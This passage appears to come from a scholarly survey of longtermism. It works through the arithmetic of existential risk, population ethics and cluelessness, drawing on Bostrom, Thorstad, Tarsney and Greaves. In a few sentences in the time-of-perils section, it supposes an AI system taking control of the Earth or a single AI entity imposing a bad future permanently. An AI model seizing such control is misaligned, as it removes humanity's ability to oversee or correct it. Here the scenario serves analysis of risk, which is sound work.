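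Steele applies the same reasoning to Parfit's comparison of peace with total war. Setiya wanted to say that a war killing 99 per cent of people is much worse than peace, but only somewhat better than extinction. Under neutrality, however, peace may not be better than extinction at all. Suppose a war cuts short the lives of ten people, leaving each with a wellbeing of 1, and nobody comes after them. In peace, the same ten have 8 each, and so do a hundred later people. In a third future, the ten have 1 each and the hundred have 9 each. This future contains the same 110 people as peace, but its total wellbeing is 910 rather than 880. If we compare populations of the same people by their totals, it is better than peace. But it differs from the war only by the addition of happy people, so under neutrality it is not better than the war. Peace therefore cannot be better than the war either, because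 if it were, the third future would be too.

This assumes that totals decide between outcomes containing the same people. Someone who gives priority to the ten existing people can reject that, but then needs another way to deal with cases like Cal's. Another reply is that the imagined future is irrelevant because nobody can bring it about. The value of peace compared with war would then depend on what other options we have, which is an unusual view of value, though perhaps not of choice.

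Steele concludes that neutrality does not protect common sense from longtermism. Even on neutrality, extra happy lives can offset any loss to people now alive, making the overall change not worse. In an abstract published by the Institute for Futures Studies (2022), she writes that the best way to resist longtermists' demands is to challenge the factual assumptions behind them. In a later chapter, "Longtermism and Neutrality about More Lives", in the volume edited by Greaves and colleagues, she formulates neutrality very broadly, as quoted in *Neutrality about Longtermism and Danaë’s Additions*, as the view that it is neither better nor worse for there to be someone with positive welfare than for there to be nobody.

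Greedy neutrality still matters for Bostrom's argument, because if survival and extinction are incommensurable, a cut in extinction risk isn't worth a hundred million lives, or any other number. But someone who adopts neutrality for this reason may also have to give up the ordinary judgement that peace is better than annihilation, which few people who find neutrality intuitive want to do.

### Large background populations

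The average view gives little weight to extra numbers unless, as Tarsney and Thomas point out in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, there is also a large background population that our choices do not affect. To see why the background makes a difference, suppose it contains $N$ people or other beings with average wellbeing $b$, and we add $n$ people with average wellbeing $w$. The overall average rises by

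$$\frac{Nb + nw}{N + n} - b = \frac{n(w - b)}{N + n}.$$

If $N$ is much larger than $n$, the denominator is almost constant, so the gain is nearly proportional to $n(w-b)$. A critical-level view with critical level $b$ would rank additions by this same quantity. For example, if a trillion background lives average 5, adding a thousand people at 8 raises the average by about three billionths, and adding two thousand raises it by about six billionths.

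Tarsney and Thomas prove similar results for a wide range of views that do not simply add up value. Various egalitarian theories, which treat inequality as bad in itself, come to agree with prioritarianism, which adds up wellbeing after giving extra weight to the worse off. Roughly, how much inequality one more life creates depends on how it compares with everyone else's. If nearly everyone else is in the background, that comparison is the same however many other people we add.

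Tarsney and Thomas's results matter in practice only if the background population is large enough. The 100 billion or so humans who have already lived are far too few for a future of $10^{16}$ lives. If they were the whole background, cutting that future to $10^{14}$ lives would lose only about a thousandth of the gain in the average. The background would also have to include past animals or inhabitants of other parts of the universe. Tarsney and Thomas think real background populations may well be large enough.

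Including animals would also change the critical level. If most of them have had bad lives, $b$ is low and possibly negative, and on the average view, adding people whose lives are slightly worse than nothing could then be an improvement. So Bostrom may recover his astronomical sum on the average view, but partly because of one of that view's least attractive features. This does not help him against neutrality, on which extra people's happiness does not count, whatever the size of the background population.

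### If only existing people count

On Bostrom's 2003 figures, with six billion people losing an average of 40 years each, extinction would cost existing people

$$6 \times 10^9 \times 40 = 2.4 \times 10^{11} \text{ years of life},$$

compared with $10^{18}$ years in his later conservative estimate for a future on Earth. Counting only existing people therefore makes extinction about four million times less bad.

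Under a person-affecting view, the people who count in practice are those alive now. Bostrom explained in a note that including future people who are going to exist makes little difference, because almost any action that significantly affects the distant future also changes who is conceived (the non-identity problem).

Speed matters to people alive today as well as safety, because some of them might live to see the settlement of space if technology advances quickly enough. Bostrom thought they might then gain billions of years of experience and much greater mental powers. He acknowledged that more resources may not make people much happier once their basic needs are met, and observed that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people of modest means. But if longer life and greater abilities do not have similarly diminishing returns, even a small chance of reaching that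 future is worth a great deal to each person alive.

Bostrom put numbers on the trade-off between speed and safety in his 2026 paper on superintelligence. He assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left, and that superintelligence could develop medicine good enough to keep everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. This would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it immediately has a probability $x$ of killing everyone, then it raises life expectancy compared with never launching it when

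$$(1 - x) \times 1400 > 40, \quad \text{that is, when } x < 97\%.$$

If successful AI would extend remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the threshold falls to 33 per cent.

The more realistic choice is between launching now and launching later, when further work has made the technology safer. Suppose the present risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent. With 40 years of life expectancy and a constant risk of death, about one person in 40 dies during a year's delay. On Bostrom's assumptions, the delay is worthwhile for existing people only if it reduces the risk by at least about two percentage points. On the total view, with a billion-year future, a reduction of one in a billion would be enough. In most of his models, the best delay for existing people is no more than a few years, and the best policy is often to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it.

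Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, remarks that this single-minded focus on people alive today is very uncharacteristic of Bostrom. The calculation behind the 97 per cent threshold also leaves out a lot. In expected years of life, a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies is the same as a deal in which 97 per cent of people certainly die and the rest get 1,400 years each. Most people would surely refuse to impose that deal, which suggests that total years of life are not all that matters, even for existing people. Existing people's interests also differ, because the old or ill have more to lose from waiting than the young and healthy. Bostrom does discuss risk aversion, discounting and priority for the worse off, and says that his results do not by themselves imply any particular policy.

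Most other dangers, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war, would kill existing people without any chance of giving them another thousand years. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that governments should spend far more on preventing such disasters even if future generations do not matter. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates to derive a 17 per cent chance of one from nuclear war, engineered pandemics or AI in the next hundred years, or about 1.85 per cent per decade. The average American would then have roughly a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

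They propose a programme for the United States that includes better protective equipment, vaccines for the most dangerous families of viruses, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety. They put its cost at less than \$400 billion over ten years and expect it to reduce the risk of global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of the population, the programme would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation.

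American agencies already have a way to decide whether that is worth the money. They ask how much people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay \$700 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk, together they would pay \$7 million to save one life on average, and economists call this the value of a statistical life. The Department of Transportation used a main figure of \$11.8 million in 2021, with \$7 million at the bottom of its range. Shulman and Thornley use the low figure, which gives a benefit of \$1.27 trillion. They then assume that the government pays all the costs immediately and gets the benefits only after ten years, and discount at 7 per cent a year:

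$$\frac{\$1.27 \text{ trillion}}{1.07^{10}} \approx \$646 \text{ billion}.$$

About 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so their share is worth about \$517 billion, still more than the cost. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. The benefits are then over 20 times the costs, assuming the main value of a statistical life and a discount rate of 3 per cent.

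The weakest part of this calculation is the estimate of how much the programme reduces risk. There has never been a global catastrophe of this size, so Shulman and Thornley have to judge how often the programme would prevent one, and they offer 0.1 points as a deliberately low figure. On their most cautious assumptions, the programme fails the cost-benefit test if the true reduction is below about 0.06 points, or 0.08 if only present Americans count. With their main value of a statistical life and a 3 per cent discount rate, it breaks even at about 0.025 points. The case for the pandemic measures is better supported because Covid-19 provides evidence of what a pandemic costs. By one estimate, it cost the United States \$16 trillion. Reducing the annual chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth \$32 billion a year, more than Shulman and Thornley expect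 the measures to cost.

None of this makes preventing catastrophe the dominant priority. At \$11.8 million per life, a cut of $10^{-8}$ in the risk of global catastrophe is worth about \$22 million to present Americans before discounting. If a cut of that size in extinction risk saves a hundred million future lives in expectation, and we count them at the same price, it is worth over a quadrillion dollars, several times what the world produces in a year. Shulman and Thornley think no democracy could adopt a policy based on such figures, because it would impose extreme costs on its citizens for minute reductions in risk. They also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as such a policy would.

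The two approaches still differ over projects that do little for anyone alive today. Shulman and Thornley's main example is refuges meant to help civilisation recover from a catastrophe. A refuge that saves a few thousand people out of eight billion hardly changes anyone's chance of survival, so present citizens have little self-interested reason to pay for it. If people who would otherwise never exist count, those few thousand survivors could matter more than everyone who died, because of the descendants they could have. Shulman and Thornley suggest that longtermists try to persuade fellow citizens to value such projects, and that governments then fund the projects as far as citizens are willing to pay.

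## How much future a cut in risk secures

A refuge that keeps a few thousand people alive, or anything else that gets humanity through the present century, secures a long future only if later generations also survive the catastrophes they face. Bostrom reached his hundred million lives by multiplying a cut in risk of $10^{-8}$ by the number of people who could live on Earth in the next billion years. If other disasters are likely to follow, avoiding one this century saves far fewer people than that number.

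### When every century is equally dangerous

Suppose that each century of human life has value $v$, and that in each century humanity has the same probability $r$ of dying out, in which case neither that century nor any later one produces any value. Humanity gets through one century with probability $1-r$, through two with probability $(1-r)^2$, and so on. The expected value of the future is then

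$$v(1-r) + v(1-r)^2 + v(1-r)^3 + \dots = v\,\frac{1-r}{r}.$$

The future is worth four centuries if the risk per century is 20 per cent, and 999 centuries if it is 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose we cut this century's risk by a fraction $f$, from $r$ to $(1-f)r$, and leave later risks as they were. The chance of getting through this century rises by $fr$. Getting through it is worth $v$ for the century itself and $v(1-r)/r$ for everything afterwards, which comes to $v/r$. The gain is therefore

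$$fr \times \frac{v}{r} = fv.$$

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given proportion does not depend on how high the risk is. Halving it adds half a century of value, whether the risk falls from 20 per cent to 10 or from 2 per cent to 1, and removing it completely adds one century. When the risk is higher, the same proportional cut removes more danger but secures less future, and the two effects cancel exactly.

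David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward* (2023), uses this result to argue against people who believe both that existential risk is very high and that reducing it has astronomical value. Most of them think the first belief supports the second. His earlier paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), credits the underlying model to Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski.

Bostrom measured cuts in risk in absolute terms, as percentage points or fractions of them, and an absolute cut of $d$ in this century's risk is worth $dv/r$. His conservative estimate had a billion people living at a time, or $10^9$ lives per century. If the risk is 20 per cent in every century, a cut of $10^{-8}$ this century is worth

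$$\frac{10^{-8} \times 10^9}{0.2} = 50 \text{ lives}.$$

We would have to cut this century's risk from 20 per cent to 18 per cent to gain a hundred million lives. That might be possible, but it is two million times the cut Bostrom considered.

The model assumes that later centuries are no better than this one, although they might hold more people, or happier ones. Thorstad therefore considers what happens if value grows. If it grows in proportion to time, so that the second century is worth twice as much as the first and the third three times as much, then cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth is worth half of the present century, compared with a tenth of it without growth. If value grows with the square of time, the same cut is worth 4.5 centuries, and if it grows with the cube, as it might if people settled space in every direction at once, about 60. But cubic growth would have to start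 soon. If humanity needs ten centuries to reach the stars and faces a 20 per cent risk in each, it has only an 11 per cent chance of getting there.

If value instead grew exponentially, by 25 per cent every century for ever, the growth would exactly offset a 20 per cent risk each century, and the expected value of the future would be infinite. Thorstad finds such growth implausible over long periods, because income per head growing at 2.1 per cent a year would pass $10^{100}$ dollars within 110 centuries.

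We might also make every later century safer, for example by founding an institution that lasts. On the original model, cutting the risk in every century by a tenth, from 20 to 18 per cent, is worth five ninths of a century. Cutting it by 90 per cent, to 2 per cent, is worth 45 centuries. That benefit is large, but today's policies would have to keep working for as long as humanity exists.

### Risk in one century and over the whole future

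Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that calculations like Bostrom's run together period risk, the chance of catastrophe in one stretch of time, and cumulative risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe over the whole future. If the period risk is $r$ in each of $N$ centuries, the cumulative risk is

$$1 - (1-r)^N.$$

Bostrom's sum works only for a cut in cumulative risk. A billion years is ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a $10^{-8}$ chance of surviving them all, we need

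$$(1-r)^{10{,}000{,}000} = 10^{-8}, \quad \text{so} \quad r \approx 1.8 \times 10^{-6}.$$

That is a risk of about two in a million per century. Thorstad gives 1.6 in a million, which is slightly too low. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15 to 20 per cent, about a hundred thousand times higher. So an improvement that looked minute seems to require near-perfect safety for a billion years, most of which are beyond our control.

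*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a reply to the paper, calculates that even if the risk were only one in a hundred thousand per *thousand years*, humanity would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting a billion years. But the chance of surviving the full billion years is a poor measure of how much future to expect, because the expected number of lives depends on how long humanity would last on average. At that level of risk, the average is about 100 million years, a tenth of the maximum.

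We could also gain a $10^{-8}$ chance of a billion-year future without making any later century safer. Suppose that if humanity gets through this century, it has a 1 per cent chance of surviving for a billion years, because later people might keep themselves safe. Then cutting this century's risk by one in a million raises the chance of that future by $10^{-8}$. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad's work, quotes Beckstead's remark that it would be overconfident to assign either a very high or a very low probability to survival for a full billion years. If he is right, Thorstad's two-in-a-million figure measures how safe later centuries would have to be, but not how much of that safety we must produce ourselves.

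The same critique questions how high the risk is, and mentions that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Nicholas Stern's figure of 0.1 per cent per year is at least ten times too high. Humanity would last 1,000 years on average at Stern's figure and 10,000 years at a figure ten times lower. Someone who finds the two figures equally credible should discount the distant future at a rate much closer to the lower one, because if humanity is still alive after several thousand years, the lower figure was probably right. Giving the two figures equal weight, humanity's chance of surviving for 10,000 years is about 18 per cent, the same as with a constant risk of 0.017 per cent per year.

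A lower constant risk makes the future longer, but it also leaves less risk to remove today, so halving this century's risk still adds half a century to the future's expected length. Our actions can secure a great deal of future only if the risk is substantial now and much lower later.

### Other dangers in the background

Thorstad's second criticism is that reducing one risk achieves less if others remain. His example is an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie (2017) of what it costs to save a year of life by spending \$250 billion on biosecurity, which means protection against engineered or accidentally released diseases. They divide the cost by three numbers multiplied together: the number of biological catastrophes to expect per century, the life-years lost in each, and the share of catastrophes that the spending would prevent. They put the second number at $10^{16}$, for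 ten billion people living on Earth for a million years, and the third at 1 per cent. If there is a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe per century, the cost is

$$\frac{\$250 \text{ billion}}{0.02 \times 10^{16} \times 0.01} = \$0.125 \text{ per life-year}.$$

This assumes that humanity would survive for the full million years if it avoided a plague. Thorstad instead assumes a total risk of 20 per cent in every century, including the 2 per cent from disease. The spending lowers that total to 19.98 per cent, which raises the expected future from 4 centuries to 4.005. With $10^{12}$ life-years in a century, the gain is five billion life-years, at \$50 each.

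Millett and Snyder-Beattie used three methods to estimate the chance of a biological catastrophe, and the full comparison has a row for each. The last column covers spending that makes only the present century safer.

| Method | Catastrophes per century | Original cost per life-year | With 20% total risk | With 20% total risk, effect on this century only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 to 0.02 | \$0.125 to \$5 | \$50 to \$200 | \$250 to \$1,000 |
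| 2 | 0.0000016 to 0.00008 | \$31 to \$1,600 | \$12,500 to \$625,000 | \$60,000 to \$3.1 million |
| 3 | 0.00005 to 0.00014 | \$18 to \$50 | \$7,100 to \$20,000 | \$35,000 to \$100,000 |

(The \$5 in the first row seems to be a misprint for \$0.50, which is what the stated formula gives.)

Thorstad compares these figures with a cost of about \$100 per life-year for the best global health charities. Biosecurity costs less than that in nearly all of the original estimates. In the revised estimates, it costs less only in part of the first row, and nowhere in the last column.

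The revised figures depend heavily on the assumed risk of 20 per cent per century. If total risk is 1 per cent per century, Thorstad's costs for spending that works in every century are almost the same as the original ones. This is only because two changes cancel out: humanity lasts about 100 centuries instead of 10,000, but the spending reduces the risk in all of them. If the spending reduces the risk only in this century, the cost is about a hundred times the original figure.

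The underlying objection is that we cannot estimate the risk and the size of the future separately and then multiply them, because a higher risk means fewer expected future people. With a 20 per cent risk per century, Newberry's estimate of $10^{14}$ future lives on Earth falls to an expected $4 \times 10^{10}$.

### How many people there will be

Thorstad's third criticism concerns how large the population will be while humanity lasts. Longtermists often calculate how many people a region could support and assume that roughly that many will live there. Demographers instead look at how many children people will have. The world's fertility rate has fallen from over five children per woman in 1965 to about 2.3, and it is below two in most rich countries. Demographers expect the population to peak by 2100 at no more than 11 or 12 billion and then decline.

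Mike Geruso and Dean Spears extended such projections until births dwindle away. They find that if fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. A rate of 1.8 raises the total to about 30 billion. In MacAskill's illustration of a long future on Earth, the total was $5 \times 10^{16}$. With 30 billion future lives at stake, a cut of $10^{-8}$ in the risk of losing them all is worth 300 lives.

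The decline might reverse if groups that have many children come to make up most of the population, or if technology makes raising children much easier. Thorstad replies that fertility is falling in those groups too, and that children often do not share their parents' taste for large families. Washing machines, disposable nappies and shorter working hours have not stopped the decline so far.

Those are good reasons to expect a smaller population in the next century or two, but they are much weaker evidence about the next million years. A population with 1.66 children per couple shrinks by about a sixth in each generation, and after a hundred generations the eight billion people alive today would have fewer than a hundred descendants. The projection of 30 billion lives is therefore in effect a forecast of gradual extinction, and it assumes that nobody manages to stop the decline for 3,000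 years. If there is even a 1 per cent chance of a recovery that leads to $10^{14}$ lives, the expected number of future lives is over $10^{12}$.

Thorstad's point does affect priorities, however. If the main obstacle to a large future is that people stop having enough children, then raising the birth rate might do as much good, on the total view, as preventing a catastrophe. He also notes that digital minds programmed to multiply might fill the available space much more readily than human families. Someone who wants the largest possible population might then care more about creating such minds than about human safety, a conclusion he leaves readers to judge.

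### If the danger is temporary

The most direct way to restore the value of reducing risk is to deny that the danger is permanent. According to the time of perils hypothesis, existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. The astronomer Carl Sagan named this period of high risk the "time of perils". He imagined that many civilisations gain the power to destroy themselves, and that those which learn to limit its use survive.

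Suppose the risk is 20 per cent this century and 0.01 per cent in every later one. Getting through this century is then worth 10,000 centuries of value. Halving the present risk raises the chance of getting through by ten percentage points, so it adds

$$0.1 \times 10{,}000\,v = 1{,}000\,v.$$

With a constant risk, the same action added half a century.

The hypothesis matters even if we are not confident in it. At a credence of only 1 per cent, it still contributes about 10 centuries, twenty times as much as the constant-risk model allows. A critic therefore has to show that a lasting fall in risk is extremely unlikely, which is harder than showing that it is unproven.

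The length of the dangerous period also matters. If it lasts $N$ centuries, with risk $r$ in each, and the safe future after it has value $V_{\text{safe}}$, then *High risk, low reward* gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a fraction $f$ as

$$fv\left[1-(1-r)^N\right] + fr(1-r)^{N-1}\,V_{\text{safe}}.$$

The first term is less than one century. The second is the extra chance of surviving this century, multiplied by the chance of surviving the rest of the dangerous ones and by the value of the safe future. For a cut of a tenth in a risk of 20 per cent, the total gains in centuries are:

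| Length of the dangerous period | 1% risk afterwards | 0.1% afterwards | 0.01% afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares this with a personal danger. If you have a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of this weekend but can expect a long life afterwards, it makes sense to spend a lot on staying alive. If the danger lasts a year, you will almost certainly die whatever you do, so you would do better to enjoy the days you have.

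Even if the dangerous period is short, the value of reducing risk can fall far below Bostrom's original figure of a hundred million lives. With a billion lives per century and a later risk of 0.01 per cent per century, a cut of $10^{-8}$ in this century's risk is worth 100,000 lives, or 1,000 if our credence in this scenario is 1 per cent. Both figures exceed the 80 present lives that the same cut saves in expectation. To reach Bostrom's figure, we need to be confident that the later risk will be well below one in ten million per century.

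Small credences in very safe futures can still account for most of the expected value of surviving this century. A 1 per cent credence that the later risk is one in 10,000 per century adds 100 expected centuries, and a 0.1 per cent credence that it is one in a million adds 1,000. The expected value therefore depends on how much credence we give to an enormous fall in risk, as well as to any fall at all.

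### Reasons to expect a fall in risk

A constant risk of 20 per cent per century is a simplification. Humanity has already survived for about 2,000 centuries, which would be practically impossible at that level of risk. Anyone who thinks the risk is that high now must think it rose recently, probably because of new technology. It could now stay high, rise further or fall again. Historical evidence doesn't very clearly support any of these outcomes, though Thorstad argues that if new technology has made the world more dangerous, we might expect more powerful technology to increase the danger further.

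One hope is that people and institutions will become wiser. Ord compares humanity to an adolescent that may yet acquire prudence, patience and unity. Thorstad objects that this account lacks detail, and he tries to put a limit on what unity could achieve. A united humanity would have twenty times as many citizens to protect as a country with 5 per cent of the world's people, and so at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction. Compared with India or China, which each have over 15 per cent, it would have less than seven times as much.

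That limit applies to how much a government cares about the risk, which might have little to do with how much the risk falls. Two rival states may both build dangerous weapons that neither would want without the other. Uniting them could remove most of the danger without making either government care more about its citizens' survival.

Safety that depends on wise institutions must also last, but each generation bears only a small part of the loss from extinction and cannot punish later generations for carelessness. In "Three mistakes", Thorstad calculates that if our generation runs a one in ten risk, about 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk to bring the average down to one in a million. This is a good argument against expecting a very low average risk over the whole of history. But if we survive, the risk we ran does not make later generations any less safe.

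Another argument comes from an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner (2020), in which a society divides its workers and researchers between producing things to consume and producing safety. As people grow richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives, and they have more to lose if they die. The best policy is therefore to move resources into safety, and under certain conditions this drives existential risk towards zero fast enough to give humanity a real chance of surviving for billions of years. Risk first rises and then falls, as some economists expect pollution to do when a country develops.

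Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the time of perils, but he has two main doubts. The first is that consumption causes the danger in the model, whereas the people most worried about extinction mainly fear new technologies, which safety research can also produce. A system for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect them towards it, and Ord thinks developing one now would be a bad idea for that reason. The second is that Aschenbrenner's result describes what a society *should* spend on safety, but real governments tend to spend too little on protecting the whole world because each would prefer the others to pay.

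In an online discussion of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, one participant suggested, without having checked, that the model's conclusion depends mainly on the assumption that safety research reduces risk exponentially and fast enough. If that is right, the model shows how risk could fall, but most of the evidence that it *will* fall would have to come from elsewhere.

Settling other planets would protect humanity against disasters that strike only one planet. It would protect best against natural disasters, such as asteroid impacts, but Ord estimates the existential risk from these over the next century at only one in 10,000, out of a total of one in six. Thorstad doubts that a colony on Mars would stop an AI system that had taken control of the Earth, or a group determined to spread a lethal disease. Settlements many light years apart would have years of warning, but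 humanity probably won't have them for thousands of years. They could therefore keep risk low once it had fallen, but humanity would have to survive until then by other means.

Advanced AI might reduce the risk much sooner, perhaps by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every other danger. Thorstad says in a note that this argument raises too many questions about AI to answer in a paper, so his case against the time of perils does not address one of the main reasons people give for believing in it. The argument has a serious weakness, though, because many of the people who make it also think that AI is among the largest sources of risk. A single entity able to prevent every catastrophe might also be able to impose a bad future permanently, which would be an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition.

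None of these arguments makes a low-risk future probable on its own. But Thorstad's objections mostly show that nobody has established the hypothesis, and they do not reduce its probability below, say, 1 per cent. He has a much better case against treating the lives of the next billion years as nearly certain if we survive this century.

### Benefits that later events cancel

Christian Tarsney (2023), in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, allows for continuing risk in a different way. He compares two uses of \$1 million. Spending it on public health in poor countries would provide about 10,000 quality-adjusted life years, each equivalent to a year in full health. Spending it on reducing existential risk would slightly raise the probability that an intelligent civilisation exists 1,000 years from now.

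That benefit lasts until some later event cancels it. The event could be another catastrophe, since a civilisation that dies out in the year 5000 gains nothing afterwards from having survived the year 3000. It could also be the arrival of a replacement. If humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved on Earth or come from elsewhere, and from then on the universe would contain a civilisation whether or not we had saved ours. (Someone who cares about humankind itself would not regard a replacement as cancelling the benefit.)

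Let $p$ be the increase in the chance of surviving the first 1,000 years, $V(t)$ the value that a civilisation produces per year at a time $t$ years after that, and $r$ the rate per year of events that cancel the benefit. The chance that no such event has happened by time $t$ is $e^{-rt}$, so the expected value of the spending is

$$p \int_0^{T} V(t)\, e^{-rt}\, dt,$$

where $T$ is the time after which no life is possible. The factor $e^{-rt}$ works like a discount for the chance of extinction, not like pure time preference.

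Tarsney deliberately sets $p$ low. He supposes that if all of humanity worked on nothing but survival for the next thousand years, the chance of surviving that period would rise by only one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so $p$ is $2 \times 10^{-14}$.

He then considers two futures. In one, people stay in the Solar System, and the Earth keeps producing about as much value each year as it does now for 500 million years. In the other, they begin settling the stars 1,000 years from now and spread in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light, with an average of 300 million people around each star. The number of settled stars grows roughly with the cube of time.

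If people stay on Earth, reducing existential risk does more good than public health spending only if $r$ is below about 0.000000012 per year, or roughly one event every 80 million years. Tarsney thinks this threshold is extremely demanding, since new intelligent species might well evolve on Earth more often than that. If people settle the stars, the threshold is 0.000135 per year, or about 1.3 per cent per century. He thinks the true rate is plausibly, but not obviously, lower.

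Cubic growth also makes the result very sensitive to $r$. Over the range where most of the value comes from settling our galaxy, a rate ten times lower makes the spending about 10,000 times as valuable, because the population has ten times as long to grow and grows with the cube of time. At a rate of one event every 100,000 years, the spending is worth over 30,000 times as much as spending on public health, and nearly all of its value comes within the first million years. The case for the far future can therefore succeed on this model without relying on what happens in a billion years.

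The thresholds also depend on the other inputs. Thorstad objects that settlers would not move on as soon as they arrived. If they take 1,000 years to fill a new planet before travelling another five light years, the frontier advances at about 0.5 per cent of the speed of light, and the threshold falls from 1.3 per cent per century to about 0.15 per cent. Tarsney considers a case that raises the threshold, in which $p$ is $10^{-10}$ and the Solar System produces a hundred times as much value as the Earth does today. Reducing risk is then better even if nobody settles the stars, provided that $r$ is below about 0.006 per year, or 45 per cent per century. No defensible estimate of $p$ is precise enough to determine which of these thresholds is right.

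Nobody knows the true values, so Tarsney also asks how much credence the favourable ones need. He suggests giving at least a one in a thousand chance to the settlement of the stars and, if that happens, at least a one in a thousand chance to a rate of no more than one cancelling event per million years. Even at the combined odds of one in a million, this possibility makes reducing existential risk about 47 times as good as public health spending. A small chance of lasting safety can have this effect because Tarsney's model, unlike the constant-risk model, treats the danger after the year 3000 as separate from the danger before it. But the advantage then depends on both a one in a million possibility and a two in a hundred trillion chance of making any difference, and Tarsney is uneasy about relying on such small probabilities.

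## Whether we can foresee the effects of our actions

In Tarsney's model, a million dollars has only a minute chance of saving humanity, but the model assumes that the money doesn't make extinction more likely. Attempts to reduce a risk can increase it. A campaign about the dangers of engineered viruses may alert governments to a weakness, but it may also give a terrorist the idea of exploiting it. If we cannot tell which effect is greater, the size of the future gives us no reason to run the campaign, because a larger future increases the possible harm as much as the possible benefit.

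### Effects that cancel

Mogensen (2019) retells a story in *Maximal cluelessness* about Johann Kühberger, who as a boy is said to have rescued the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube. Kühberger could not have known what would follow, and we are usually in the same position. Greaves points out in *Cluelessness* that even helping an old woman across the road delays her, you and everyone you both meet by a few seconds. Delays like these change which children people conceive, and those children go on to affect many others.

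Greaves denies that such effects fade over time or that the good and bad ones cancel out. The number of people whose existence depends on the delay grows with each generation, and the effects tend not to cancel exactly. If an act has $n$ independent later effects, each equally likely to be good or bad by one unit, the average size of the net effect grows with $\sqrt{n}$. It is about 80 units for 10,000 effects and about 800 for a million. The unforeseen effects of helping the woman therefore almost certainly matter more than the help itself, and we can never be much more than 50 per cent confident that helping her will turn out for the best.

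We can still compare expected values. For every story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible one in which *not* helping her does. If we give both stories in each pair equal credence, they contribute nothing to the difference in expected value, and we can decide by the effects we foresee. Greaves calls this kind of ignorance simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless.

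Lenman objected that such reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, which tells us to give possibilities equal credence when our evidence favours none of them. Applied without restriction, the principle leads to contradictions. If you know only that a book's cover is a single colour, your credence that it is red should be a half, because it is either red or not red, but also a quarter, because it might be red, blue, green or yellow. Greaves replies that the principle needs restrictions, but that we cannot abandon it altogether. Statisticians use something like it to interpret medical trials. Without it, we could not criticise someone who admitted having no reason to think that helping the woman, rather than the alternative, would produce the dictator, but was 90 per cent confident that it would.

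### Reasons on both sides

Greaves's other kind of cluelessness, which she calls complex, arises when we have some reasons to think that the unforeseen effects of one act would tend to be much better than those of another, some reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh the two sets of reasons against each other.

Her example is bed nets. By saving lives, they may make later generations larger, but parents who expect their children to survive may choose to have fewer, and studies disagree about how much the fall in births offsets the fall in deaths. Even if we knew the effect on population, we would still have to decide whether it was good. A larger population puts more strain on the natural world, but it may also produce more inventions. Emily Clough has raised a different worry, that foreign-funded health services weaken the pressure on governments to provide their own.

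The arguments that the world is overpopulated and the arguments that it is underpopulated are not symmetrical, and no plausible principle requires us to give a claim 50 per cent credence whenever the arguments about it are inconclusive. Many attempts to reduce existential risk raise the same problem. For example, our knowledge of asteroids gives us little evidence about whether a deflection system is more likely to be used for defence or for attack.

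Greaves observes that decisions about going to war, choosing a job or having children also meet her three conditions, yet most people make them without despair. It may therefore be a mistake to be paralysed by the same uncertainty about charity, or the three conditions may not capture what is troubling about it. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019), a discussion note, is more pessimistic and rejects the distinction between simple and complex cases altogether.

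### Credences that cover a range

The obvious response to complex cluelessness is to "run the numbers" anyway, as Lewis (2023) puts it in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, and choose whatever is best in expectation. Greaves allows that this may be correct. However, it is unclear where the numbers would come from.

Suppose a programme is meant to reduce existential risk, and our evidence allows its effect on the probability of catastrophe to be anywhere from $-10^{-6}$ to $+2 \times 10^{-6}$. With Bostrom's conservative $10^{16}$ future lives at stake, the expected value of the programme is somewhere between

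$$10^{16} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{10} \quad \text{and} \quad -10^{16} \times 2 \times 10^{-6} = -2 \times 10^{10} \text{ lives}.$$

If we weight every figure in the range equally, the programme raises the risk by $0.5 \times 10^{-6}$ on average, an expected loss of five billion lives. If we are instead 75 per cent confident in the best figure and 25 per cent confident in the worst, we expect a gain of 2.5 billion lives. Whether we expect the programme to save or lose lives therefore depends on weights for which we have almost no evidence.

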